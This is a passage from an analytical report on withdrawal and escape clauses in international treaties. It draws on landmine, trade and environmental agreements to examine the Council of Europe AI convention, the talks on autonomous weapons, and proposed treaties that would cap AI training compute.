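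The rule meant to keep members in the treaty during wartime may also have given the five that left a reason to go while they were still at peace. An attack during the six months of notice would prevent a member from leaving, so a government that expects an attack cannot wait to see whether it comes before giving notice.

### Did rigid terms drive members out?

The landmine ban is the best support for the view that rigid terms drive members out of treaties. A government that wanted mines for one stretch of border had to choose between full compliance and leaving, because it could not have made a reservation for that border when it joined and could not suspend the ban later. Estonia left without planning to use mines at all, which suggests that it mainly wanted the option. A looser treaty might have been enough to keep the countries that left. All five of them have remained in an older agreement,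 a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which regulates the use of mines without banning them, but it also requires much less of its members.

The other treaties in this section suggest the opposite. The supreme-interests clause is about as generous as an exit clause can be while still requiring a reason, and the United States and North Korea used it to leave. The Washington Naval Treaty had review conferences, wartime suspension and an end date, but Japan still gave notice at the first opportunity. None of these provisions could give Japan a fleet as large as Britain's without British and American consent.

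It is also hard to design a clause that would have kept Finland in the landmine ban. A right to suspend the ban in wartime would have helped little, because a country that has destroyed its mines and cannot make new ones has none to lay when war starts. A right to keep large stocks in peacetime would have helped, but would have given up one of the treaty's main achievements. The treaty's terms were the same in 2025 as when Finland joined in 2012, but Russia's behaviour had changed.

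Threats do not always lead states to leave. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the landmine ban. South Korea faces a nuclear-armed neighbour that left the NPT. It has the same right to leave but remains a party, probably more because of its alliance with the United States than because of the wording of Article X. Looking only at withdrawals makes exit clauses and threats seem more decisive than they are.

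A changed threat or ambition explains the exits from the nuclear and naval treaties better than rigid terms do. The landmine exits are harder to explain because the five countries faced the same neighbour under the same treaty at the same time, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the threat from that of the treaty's terms.

Better evidence would come from a threatened state that belonged to several treaties on similar weapons with different exit terms. If it suspended the flexible treaties and later resumed compliance, but left the rigid ones, the exit terms would explain much of its decision to leave. Lithuania's departure from the ban on cluster munitions in March 2025 does not provide this evidence, because that treaty's exit terms are just as rigid.

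Government papers could also show whether a departing state first sought an alternative to leaving. Under the landmine ban, any party can propose an amendment. A majority of the parties can call a conference to consider it, and two-thirds of those voting can adopt it. If Finland or Poland had sought an exception for border defences and the other parties had refused, that would support the case against rigid terms. If their military planners wanted millions of mines from the start, no exception acceptable to the other parties would have kept either country in the treaty.

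## Do flexible treaties go deeper and last longer?

The landmine exits all happened under one set of terms, so it is more promising to compare hundreds of treaties with different terms. This works only if researchers can measure how much each treaty required of its members and how well it lasted.

### Why high compliance can mislead

By the early 1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, had found that states generally keep their treaty promises, even without the threat of punishment. They blamed most violations on vague texts, weak administrations and unforeseen social or economic change, and they preferred consultation and technical help to sanctions.

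Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that states may comply because most treaties require little of them. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes. The orchestra may have switched to easier music, so its performance doesn't show that rehearsals are useless. Governments likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

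So a treaty's depth is what matters, but it is hard to measure because nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty. As rough substitutes, Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation when states signed or the trend before that. Suppose a state lands 100 tonnes of fish a year when it accepts a limit of 80, and its catch has been falling by 5 tonnes a year. Compared with the catch at signing, the limit requires a cut of 20 tonnes. Compared with the trend, it requires a cut of 10 tonnes after two years and none after four. If a planned subsidy would have raised the catch to 120 tonnes without the treaty, the true cut is 40.

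Arms control shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The American–Soviet SALT II agreement of 1979 required cuts in missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The START treaty of 1991 looks much deeper because it cut warheads by about 40 per cent. But Downs and colleagues point out that the baseline for START is the behaviour of a Soviet system that soon ceased to exist. Russia might have cut many of those weapons anyway.

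They also doubt the depth of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, citing economists who concluded in 1994 that most of the cuts it required were ones polluters were already prepared to make. That may be fair for the first cuts in rich countries, but the limits on developing countries had not yet begun to apply in 1994, so the economists' conclusion is a poor guide to the treaty as a whole.

The Washington Naval Treaty required more of its members, and they broke it more often. Two American aircraft carriers were close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser were each about 20 per cent larger than announced. Downs and colleagues also list the battleship Yamato, which is a weaker example because Japan started building it after the treaty expired. The other cases fit their argument that states will cheat on a demanding treaty if nobody punishes them.

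Flexible terms make compliance even harder to interpret. A state that invokes an escape clause complies with the treaty while doing what the treaty is meant to prevent. In a global recession, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) could raise enough temporary barriers to wreck the trade system without breaking any rules.

### How leniency could limit depth

Downs and colleagues use a numerical example to show why deeper treaties need stronger punishment. Two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty, and a treaty lowers both tariffs equally. As the cuts get deeper, both countries gain more from the treaty, but the reward for cheating (raising one's own tariff while the partner's stays low) grows faster.

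The partner can deter cheating by threatening to raise its own tariff. Threatening to raise it for two periods is enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent. Threatening to raise it permanently can sustain a cut of at most about 37 per cent. These figures assume that a gain in the next period is worth 95 per cent of the same gain now.

The example contains no escape clause. If it had one that protected its user from any retaliation beyond two periods, the countries could not sustain cuts much deeper than 5 per cent. A right to withdraw would do less damage, because a country that leaves loses its partner's low tariff for good, which is already the harshest punishment available. Withdrawal would weaken the treaty mainly if the country could leave, protect its industry for a year and then rejoin on the old terms.

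The argument assumes that each country does best by cheating while the other complies. If the two only had to agree on a common standard, such as the width of a railway track, neither would gain by departing from it and they would need no punishment. The example also assumes that the temptation to cheat never changes. Rosendorff and Milner view escape clauses more positively because the governments in their model face sudden bursts of pressure. The two models are compatible, since leniency makes agreements shallower when the temptation is constant but can protect a deep agreement when the temptation is occasional and severe.

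The Uruguay Round of trade talks limited retaliation against emergency trade barriers, which by itself should have made deep commitments harder to sustain. But it also greatly strengthened enforcement. Under the old rules, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members had authorised sanctions only once. Under the new rules, a ruling took effect unless every member rejected it. Downs and colleagues believe governments would not have accepted such deep commitments without this change. If they are right, the current paralysis of WTO appeals puts those commitments at risk.

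### Almost every treaty has a way out

Other political scientists start by asking why governments include particular clauses. In 2001 Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal proposed that states design a treaty to fit the problem they are trying to solve, an approach called rational design. They predicted, among other things, that states will build in more flexibility when they are less certain about the future.

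Koremenos develops the theory in *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016), the opening chapter of a book on how states design international law. If each state wants the others to cut pollution while it carries on as before, she expects the treaty to let an outside body settle disputes and to set punishments. If states disagree only about which technical standard to adopt, she expects the treaty to do neither, because no state has a reason to cheat once they have chosen one. She also expects a government that is worried about the future to ask for a right to renegotiate, suspend or leave the treaty, depending on what it fears.

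Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, uses a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations, the same sample that she and Hong used to study reservations. Of these agreements, 19 per cent have an escape clause and 70 per cent have a withdrawal clause. Many also have an end date, including more than 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, have none of these provisions.

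The sample contradicts the common picture of treaties as permanent promises, and *Contracting around International Uncertainty* finds a link between uncertainty and fixed terms, which supports the theory's prediction. *(Re)discovering the continent* argues that the variety of clauses is a sign that they matter, because governments would not otherwise take such trouble over them. This inference is less secure, because a government's care in choosing a clause is evidence only of what it expected the clause to do, and that expectation may have been wrong.

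The theory is also hard to test because only 13 agreements are rigid, and these cover different subjects and have different members. Researchers cannot convincingly compare them with treaties that offer a way out, so they have to compare degrees and kinds of flexibility instead.

### Depth: what trade agreements show

*The Politics of Trade Agreement Design* (Baccini, Dür and Elsig, 2015) is the largest comparison of depth and flexibility, covering 587 trade agreements that countries signed with selected partners between 1945 and 2009. These agreements suit the comparison because negotiators settle almost every term afresh, whereas a country joining the WTO has to accept most of the existing rules.

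The researchers measured depth by checking each agreement for 48 provisions, such as commitments to open services or public contracts to foreign firms. They measured flexibility by counting how many of four escape provisions the agreement contained. These allow a country to suspend its tariff cuts when it is short of foreign currency, protect an industry from a surge of imports, offset foreign subsidies or impose antidumping duties. They also recorded how many years countries were given to phase out their tariffs.

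Deeper agreements were more flexible on both measures. In the statistical model, the deepest agreement was 63 percentage points more likely than the shallowest to have all four escape provisions, and its phase-out was about eight years longer. Depth was less closely linked to the average number of escape provisions among democracies.

| Members of the agreement | Shallow agreements | Deep agreements |
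|---|---|---|
| All democracies | 2.88 | 3.57 |
| At least one non-democracy | 1.95 | 3.64 |

Baccini and colleagues attribute the difference to what voters notice. A tariff is a visible tax on shoppers, so a democratic government that wants to protect an industry prefers less visible tools, such as antidumping duties, and wants the right to use them even in a shallow agreement. An autocrat can keep the tariff under a shallow agreement, and needs an escape provision only when a deep agreement removes the tariff.

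Agreements with more ways to escape also had more limits on their use, such as letting a country protect an industry from import surges only while tariffs are being phased out. This fits the earlier finding that an escape clause is useful only if countries must give something up or prove their case to use it.

The study is strong evidence that depth and flexibility go together in trade agreements, but it does not establish why. Flexibility may make governments willing to promise more. Or a government may decide on a deep agreement first, and the industries that stand to lose may then demand protection. Baccini and colleagues consider the second explanation more likely for these agreements, because governments announce how ambitious a deal will be long before they discuss its escape provisions, but they did not test it. If they are right, removing the escape provisions might leave the deal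 just as deep, or might lead those industries to block it.

The link may also arise simply because long, detailed texts tend to contain more provisions of every kind, and so score higher on both lists. It remained when the researchers dropped the 147 agreements with no depth, which partly answers this objection. But counting provisions doesn't measure how much trade policy changed.

*Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (Kucik and Reinhardt 2008) came closer to isolating the effect of flexibility by comparing countries under the same trade rules. These rules let every member impose antidumping duties, but a country needs a domestic law and officials to do so. Governments opened more than 2,900 antidumping investigations between 1995 and 2006.

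Kucik and Reinhardt found, according to Baccini and colleagues, that countries able to use antidumping duties promised lower maximum tariffs when they joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade or the WTO, and kept to them as members. All the countries faced the same treaty, so the result cannot come from differences in treaty design, but it might come from differences between the countries. A government that already planned to open its markets could pass an antidumping law to calm its industries, and would have promised low tariffs without it. Kucik and Reinhardt tried to correct for this by modelling the decision to adopt such a law as well as its effects. These corrections rest on assumptions that are hard to check, but theirs is the best evidence available that escape clauses can lead countries to make deeper commitments.

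### Participation: two studies that disagree

Negotiators often assume that a more demanding treaty will attract fewer members, so they offer flexibility to persuade more states to join. *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) tested this assumption on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. It counted how many states had ratified each one by 2006, adjusting for how long the agreement had been open for ratification.

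Treaties with specific numerical targets had 30 per cent fewer ratifications than similar treaties without them. Provisions on monitoring and enforcement made no clear difference. Treaties with a procedure for settling disputes had 29 per cent more ratifications, and those that offered help to developing countries had more than seven times as many. The researchers concluded that governments do not need to weaken a treaty to attract members.

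The results are less encouraging than that conclusion. Numerical targets, the feature closest to depth in the usual sense, were the one feature associated with fewer members. Even they are an imperfect measure, since a catch limit of 110 tonnes is precise but requires no change from a state that lands 100. Bernauer and colleagues accept that many monitoring and enforcement provisions may be too weak to deter states from joining. They also suspect that negotiators include aid mainly in treaties that need both rich and poor countries, which would exaggerate its effect.

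*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) examines which of 619 environmental treaties states signed between 2004 and 2014, using a model that allows for states' influence on one another. It rates each treaty from 0 to 3 for internal flexibility, meaning reservations, exceptions and the ability to change the text, and also rates how specific the treaty's environmental duties are. It reports results as odds, meaning the chance that a state signs divided by the chance that it does not.

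| Feature of the treaty | Ratifications by 2006 (211 treaties) | Odds of signing, 2004–2014 (619 treaties) |
|---|---|---|
| Specific duties or targets | 30% lower | 3.4 times as high for each step on the scale |
| Enforcement | No clear difference | 85% lower where the treaty provides for sanctions |
| Reservations, exceptions and ways to change the text | Not tested | 2.1 times as high for each step on the scale |

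The two studies contradict each other on specific duties, and only one found that enforcement deters states from joining. The contrast might have arisen because signing is easier than ratifying, but Peacock and colleagues got similar results when they used ratifications. The studies also cover different periods and define the features differently. Nobody can yet say with much confidence how many members an environmental treaty loses by being demanding. The result for internal flexibility matches what negotiators hope, but it comes from one study in which flexibility was not the main question.

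The results on withdrawal are less favourable to flexibility. Compared with treaties that require twelve months' notice, the odds of signing were 84 per cent lower for treaties with shorter notice and more than ten times as high for those with longer notice. States seemed to care more about protection from their partners' sudden exit than about their own freedom to leave quickly. However, only about 2 per cent of the treaties, roughly a dozen, had notice periods longer than a year. In the previous decade, 1994 to 2004, long notice went with fewer signatures, so its effect is too unstable to guide anyone drafting a treaty.

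Flexibility could also remove the conflict between depth and participation by letting members promise different amounts. Bernauer and colleagues cite a formal model by Michael Gilligan (2004), in which admitting reluctant states makes a treaty shallower only if all members must adopt the same policy. Swaine's case for reservations also relies on members promising different amounts. The weakness in both arguments is that the keen states may refuse to do more than the reluctant ones.

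### Durability: the least tested claim

Koremenos argues in *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law* (2016) that flexible agreements should be more robust. States often break their promises because something unexpected happens, so an agreement that provides for surprises should give them less reason to do so. This is a sensible prediction, but none of the comparisons of trade and environmental agreements described above measured how long the agreements lasted.

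How long treaties last is hard to measure. An agreement that disappears from a government's list of treaties in force may have collapsed, or it may have reached the end date its members chose. Many agreements that expire on schedule are immediately replaced by new ones, as the coffee agreements were for years. A researcher who counted every ending as a failure would wrongly conclude that fixed terms cause treaties to fail.

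Counting withdrawals has the opposite fault, because a treaty without a withdrawal clause will have few lawful exits almost by definition, even if half its members have stopped obeying it. Few treaties have lost any members, so researchers could also detect the effect of a single clause only if it were very large.

Kucik and Reinhardt found that countries with antidumping laws kept to the lower tariffs they had promised, which is some evidence that flexibility helps commitments last. But the finding is about how individual members behaved, and the trade system as a whole might have survived with or without that flexibility.

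A treaty can also last by changing. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a conference paper on 647 environmental agreements, found that those with clauses restricting economic activity had more amendments. Its explanation is that such clauses give interest groups a reason to press for new commitments. Amendments suggest that members still care about a treaty, but they don't prove that it works, since governments may amend a treaty because it is failing.

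### When hard problems produce both flexibility and failure

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because states choose their clauses. If states ask for escape clauses mainly when they expect trouble, flexible treaties will fail more often than rigid ones even if the clauses help.

Suppose researchers follow 100 fishing treaties for 20 years. Fifty cover stable seas, where 90 per cent of treaties survive with or without an escape clause. The other 50 cover unstable seas, where the fish often move. On unstable seas, 40 per cent of treaties survive without the clause and 50 per cent survive with it. Negotiators know which seas are unstable, so they put the clause in 40 of the 50 treaties there but in only 10 of the 50 on stable seas.

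| Treaties that survive | With an escape clause | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Stable seas | 9 of 10 | 36 of 40 |
| Unstable seas | 20 of 40 | 4 of 10 |
| All | 29 of 50 (58%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

The bottom row makes the clause look harmful, although it does no damage on stable seas and helps treaties survive on unstable ones. The bias can also make flexibility look better than it is. Governments that trust each other may agree to deep cuts and also be willing to let each other suspend them, in which case trust would explain both the depth of the cuts and the clause.

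There is good evidence that states choose clauses for reasons that could themselves affect how deep a treaty goes and how long it lasts. In *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions*, Kucik (2010) found that the mix of industries in a country strongly predicts the design of its trade agreements. The same industries influence how far its government can cut tariffs. In *Design Trade-Offs Under Power Asymmetry*, Morin, Tremblay-Auger and Peacock (2021) argue that when an environmental treaty between states of very unequal power sets up a regular conference of its members, the powerful states find it hard to convince weaker ones that they will not abuse the conference. That gives weaker states a reason to want an escape or withdrawal clause, but a treaty between such unequal states may be fragile whatever clauses it has.

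Researchers can correct for differences they can measure. In the invented example, sorting the treaties by type of sea reveals the true effect. For real treaties, someone has to judge how uncertain or divisive the problem was, often after learning how it turned out. The standard statistical remedy is to find something that influenced the choice of clause but had no other effect on the result. Bernauer and colleagues would have needed one such factor for each of eight design features, and concluded that finding them was impossible. They think their study probably understates how much specific duties deter states from joining, because negotiators may already have weakened the text to attract members.

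These studies also miss failed negotiations, because treaty databases contain only the treaties that states concluded. If an escape clause would have rescued some of the talks that collapsed, the studies leave out its greatest benefit. They may also leave out its greatest harm, if the clause would have let governments sign a deal they never meant to keep.

The most convincing comparisons look at the same problem under different rules. Kucik and Reinhardt compared countries that had the same escape clause but differed in their ability to use it. The 1990 London ozone meeting is another case, though it is better evidence on speed than on durability.

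Negotiators' habits may provide more cases to compare. Peacock and colleagues found that a state's odds of signing a treaty roughly doubled if it already belonged to four treaties with the same notice period instead of one. They suggest that officials prefer clauses they know, even when another would suit the problem better. This counts somewhat against rational design, but it could help researchers, because a notice period copied from the negotiators' last treaty depends less on how hard the new problem is. Researchers could then compare treaties whose negotiators had different habits. The comparison would be most reliable where the habit came from an unrelated subject, because officials who always work on difficult fisheries may have learned to ask for short notice periods.

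## How have states hedged the AI treaty they have already signed?

Governments have already built hedges into the first international AI treaty meant to be legally binding, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024.

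Most of the duties in the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) are general. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures to protect privacy, equality and democratic processes in the design and use of AI. A few duties are more specific. People must be able to get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially informed, and each party must have an independent body to check compliance. But a state can often comply by keeping laws it already has. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters did not intend to create any new human rights. The convention's depth is therefore modest even before its exclusions are considered.

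### What the clauses allow

Article 3 applies the whole convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a firm that screens benefit claims for a ministry. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

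According to the drafters, the duty to address AI risks from private companies is binding, but a government can meet it without new legislation, even through voluntary measures. They expect states that choose the lighter option to do more as their regulation develops, but the treaty doesn't require it. A party may amend its declaration at any time, so it could also move from the full obligations to the lighter option.

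The same article says that a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. These activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The drafters read the exclusion fairly narrowly. In their view, the convention still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses, and it covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake.

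Unlike the security exception in trade law, this exclusion does not contain the words "which it considers", so the text does not make each state the only judge of what counts as national security. In practice there may be no other judge, because the convention leaves disputes to negotiation or any other peaceful means the parties choose, and its conference of the parties can only make recommendations. The convention does not cover national defence at all, and neither does the Council of Europe's statute.

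The convention also excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once released, a system must in principle comply, including in its design, so the exclusion mostly delays scrutiny until release. That may do little harm with a hiring tool, which cannot reject anyone until an employer uses it. The delay matters more for a highly capable model that could cause damage if stolen before release. Proposals to limit AI development mainly concern this pre-release stage. The convention doesn't define "made available for use", so it is unclear whether a model used only by its developer's staff would qualify.

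Article 34 permits only one reservation, for federal states. The American government, for example, could accept the convention for federal agencies and merely encourage the 50 states to follow it. No country has made this reservation so far. Article 34 is strict, but the treaty is flexible elsewhere, like the labour conventions that prohibit reservations but let states leave out whole industries. Governments can already exclude their security services and choose a light approach to companies, so there are few other clauses they would want to reserve.

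A party may leave at any time without giving reasons. Its exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed from receipt of its notice, so a notice received on 10 January would take effect on 1 May. That is shorter notice than usual, but short notice is less risky here than in a fishing treaty, because a party's main duties are to people under its own authority, and it gains no head start over its partners by leaving suddenly.

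Changing the convention is much harder than leaving it. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so a single government could keep all the exclusions in place.

### Three declarations about companies

Only Norway, Ukraine and the EU have declared how they will deal with private companies. The Dutch government's treaty database reproduces all three declarations (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

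| | Norway | Ukraine | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | On signing, September 2024 | On signing, May 2025 | On ratifying, May 2026 |
| Choice | Full principles and obligations | Other appropriate measures | Full principles and obligations |
| Means | Not specified | Not specified | Mainly the EU's AI Act |
| Limits | None stated | Not in territory occupied by Russia | Companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU |

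Norway makes the broadest promise, since it accepts the full obligations for private companies and names no law that might limit those obligations. Ukraine promises only that its measures will be consistent with the convention's aim. It could still regulate companies as strictly as Norway does, but under its declaration other governments would have little basis for complaint if it didn't.

The EU chose the same option as Norway but will carry it out through the AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates companies directly. This adds few new duties for companies in Europe, but it turns part of the EU's domestic policy into an international commitment. If the EU later weakened the AI Act substantially, other parties could ask whether it was still applying the convention's principles, although the EU could respond by amending its declaration.

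Norway and Ukraine have not ratified, so their declarations do not yet bind them. The other 18 signatories can wait until ratification to choose. Galbraith's work on treaty options suggests that many governments would have accepted whichever option the treaty made the default. Article 3 has no default, because every party must declare a choice. Three declarations are too few to show what governments do when they must choose.

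### Many signatures, one ratification

By October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, according to Overheid.nl. Fifteen of the states are members of the Council of Europe, and the others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so it counts towards the five but not the three. The convention enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification. Even if four more states had ratified at the end of October, it would have entered into force only in February 2027. It is therefore not in force in December 2026 and has no parties.

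Some websites misreport the treaty's status. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. None of the three had ratified it, and France has not signed separately, because the EU signed on behalf of its members.

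### Were the exclusions worth it?

Early drafts of the treaty covered both public bodies and companies, and gave people affected by AI specific rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision. Negotiators removed both features in the July 2023 draft. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, drew on interviews about the negotiations and found that far fewer company representatives attended the plenary meetings after that draft, because they had realised that the treaty would create no direct obligations for them.

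Civil society groups such as AlgorithmWatch and Access Now argued that most AI risks to human rights and democracy came from companies. They said a treaty that let governments leave companies out would be largely symbolic, and that the security exclusion could become a cover for abuses. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls the provision on companies a "get-out clause".

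Negotiators answered that few states would have joined a stricter treaty. The United States, with support from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, said it could accept binding rules only on government use of AI, including use by contractors. Congress had not decided how to regulate companies, and the president's existing powers mostly covered federal agencies. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted the convention to cover companies unless a state opted out. But many EU governments cared more about wide membership than a demanding text, partly because the AI Act would apply to them anyway.

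A state that does not apply the full obligations to companies still has a duty to address the risks those companies create. The result is therefore closer to a compromise, although Hoxtell describes it as the opt-in that the Americans wanted.

The two sides reversed positions on national security. American officials wanted the convention to cover it, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the convention. The Americans eventually gave way. The EU's own members therefore required the exclusion, rather than offering it as a concession to attract reluctant countries from outside Europe.

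The exclusions also differ in how much they weaken the treaty. The choice on companies works like the reservations that Swaine defends, since Norway can accept the full duty while a more reluctant state accepts less. The exclusions for security, defence and unreleased systems reduce what the treaty requires of every party, including those that would have accepted more.

The critics are largely right about the most advanced AI. Private companies build most of it, and the convention lets a government mostly ignore them until they release a system and rely on voluntary measures after that. But the convention covers AI in policing, welfare, asylum and the courts, where a bad decision can deprive someone of their liberty or income. Security services remain subject to existing human rights treaties, although not to the convention's specific duties on AI.

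The treaty does not yet have the wide membership that was supposed to justify these concessions. Only five of the eleven states from outside the Council of Europe that took part in the negotiations have signed; Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. China, India and Russia did not take part in the talks. The main benefit of the company clause was the United States' signature, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the country will ratify the treaty under President Trump.

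The convention's own rules also limit membership for now. A state that did not take part in the negotiations cannot join until the convention is in force, and then only if every party agrees to invite it. Brazil, Chile, Ghana and South Korea have expressed interest in observing the Council of Europe's work on AI, but none of them can sign yet.

The treaty requires little, yet ratification has been slow. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports one explanation from the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". Governments gain a reputation for supporting human rights in AI by signing, and little more by ratifying. Ratification may require a vote in parliament and new domestic rules. Each ratification would also help start the conference of the parties, which could gradually develop shared expectations about how governments should regulate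 AI. If Jimoh is right, further concessions would not have brought many more ratifications.

It is too early to call the AI convention a failure. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention had the same threshold for entering into force, took more than two and a half years to do so, and later attracted many members outside Europe. Still, the concessions negotiators made in 2024 have so far brought mostly signatures rather than ratifications.

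### Autonomous weapons: leaving the legal status open

The Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence, so it does not cover weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, that convention's members decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

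A group of government experts has two years to do this and will also recommend whether the result should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the possibility was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on a binding text.

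Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. It argues that the laws of war already cover these weapons, and it delayed the start of the conference by demanding limits on EU and NGO participation, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*. The United States sought wording everyone could accept, but it did not want a binding treaty and proposed a five-year timetable. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, citing The Guardian, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement.

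Most governments wanted to go further. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had supported negotiations, and China was among those that supported a new protocol or said they were willing to. But the weapons convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties could block a decision.

Governments have left open whether new rules on autonomous weapons would be legally binding, so they have hedged before there is any treaty to join. Russia and the United States did not need this hedge to avoid new obligations, since members of the weapons convention can choose which of its protocols to accept. They may have been more worried that a binding rule would put pressure on states outside it, as the landmine ban did for years. Governments negotiated that ban outside the weapons convention, in talks that no single state could block. Supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons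 could do the same, but probably without several of the states that are developing these weapons.

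## How could states leave a treaty limiting advanced AI without restarting a race?

No treaty in force limits how powerful an AI system may be. Researchers have drafted treaties that would set a compute threshold, a cap on the number of calculations (counted in FLOP) that a developer may use to train a model. They fear a race in which states and companies neglect safety to stay ahead of each other. If one state leaves such a treaty and trains a larger model, the others may feel they have to follow, which is why much of the treaty's value depends on its exit terms.

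### Three sets of exit terms

The oldest draft, Miotti's (2023) *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, bans AI systems trained with more than 10^24 floating-point operations. The draft copies the supreme-interests clause that the United States and North Korea used to leave earlier weapons treaties. A departing state must describe the extraordinary events that endanger it, and its exit takes effect six months after the UN Secretary-General receives the notice. Members must report where they keep large numbers of advanced chips, but the draft has no rule on what happens to those chips when a state leaves.

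The strictest terms are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if built with present methods. The proposed agreement also sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, under a coalition led by the United States and China. A member may leave on the same ground as in Miotti's draft, with twelve months' notice. During that year it must help the other members ensure that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must send its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad, to a place the coalition approves, or disable them permanently. A cluster is large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia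 H100s, a widely used AI chip, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. After leaving, the state may still face "Protective Actions", which can include military strikes on its AI hardware.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends terms for an agreement but does not draft a full treaty. The agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safely raising its limit on frontier AI. If the members could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

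| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date | Unlimited | Five years, perhaps two more |
| Ground for leaving | Supreme interests, with reasons | Supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | Six months | Twelve months | Four months |
| The leaver's chips | No rule | Removed or disabled | No rule |
| After exit | No special rule | Protective Actions still possible | No special rule |

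An earlier version of MIRI's draft, on the If Anyone Builds It website, had the same terms but put an international agency in charge of withdrawals. The 2025 version gives that job to a technical body and the members of an Executive Council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus. If either country gave notice of withdrawal, it would stay on the council for another year, and the withdrawal article does not suspend its vote. It could therefore veto short-notice inspections of its own suspected sites during that year, when the other country would most want them.

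### How Finke chooses the terms

Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed the agreement, and that a few countries outside it have some ability to develop advanced AI, though less than the signatories. He also assumes that members cannot switch off each other's data centres, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

He judges each way of ending or loosening the limit by four criteria, which he ranks in this order of importance. Accuracy means that the limit loosens only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to game the test. Preservation of sovereignty means that a government can still leave the treaty if its view of AI changes. Verifiability means that everyone can tell whether the condition has been met. Precedent means that similar terms have worked in earlier treaties. He grades the options as follows.

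| When the limit loosens or ends | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| After a fixed time | Low | High | Medium | High |
| When a member withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| After a period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Once a global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
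| After enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| On conditions the members set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Only progress in safety and preparedness scores high on accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to define sufficient progress. Finke therefore leaves the definition to the new organisation. He takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to do research before agreeing to any cuts, but under his proposal the limit on AI would apply from the first day.

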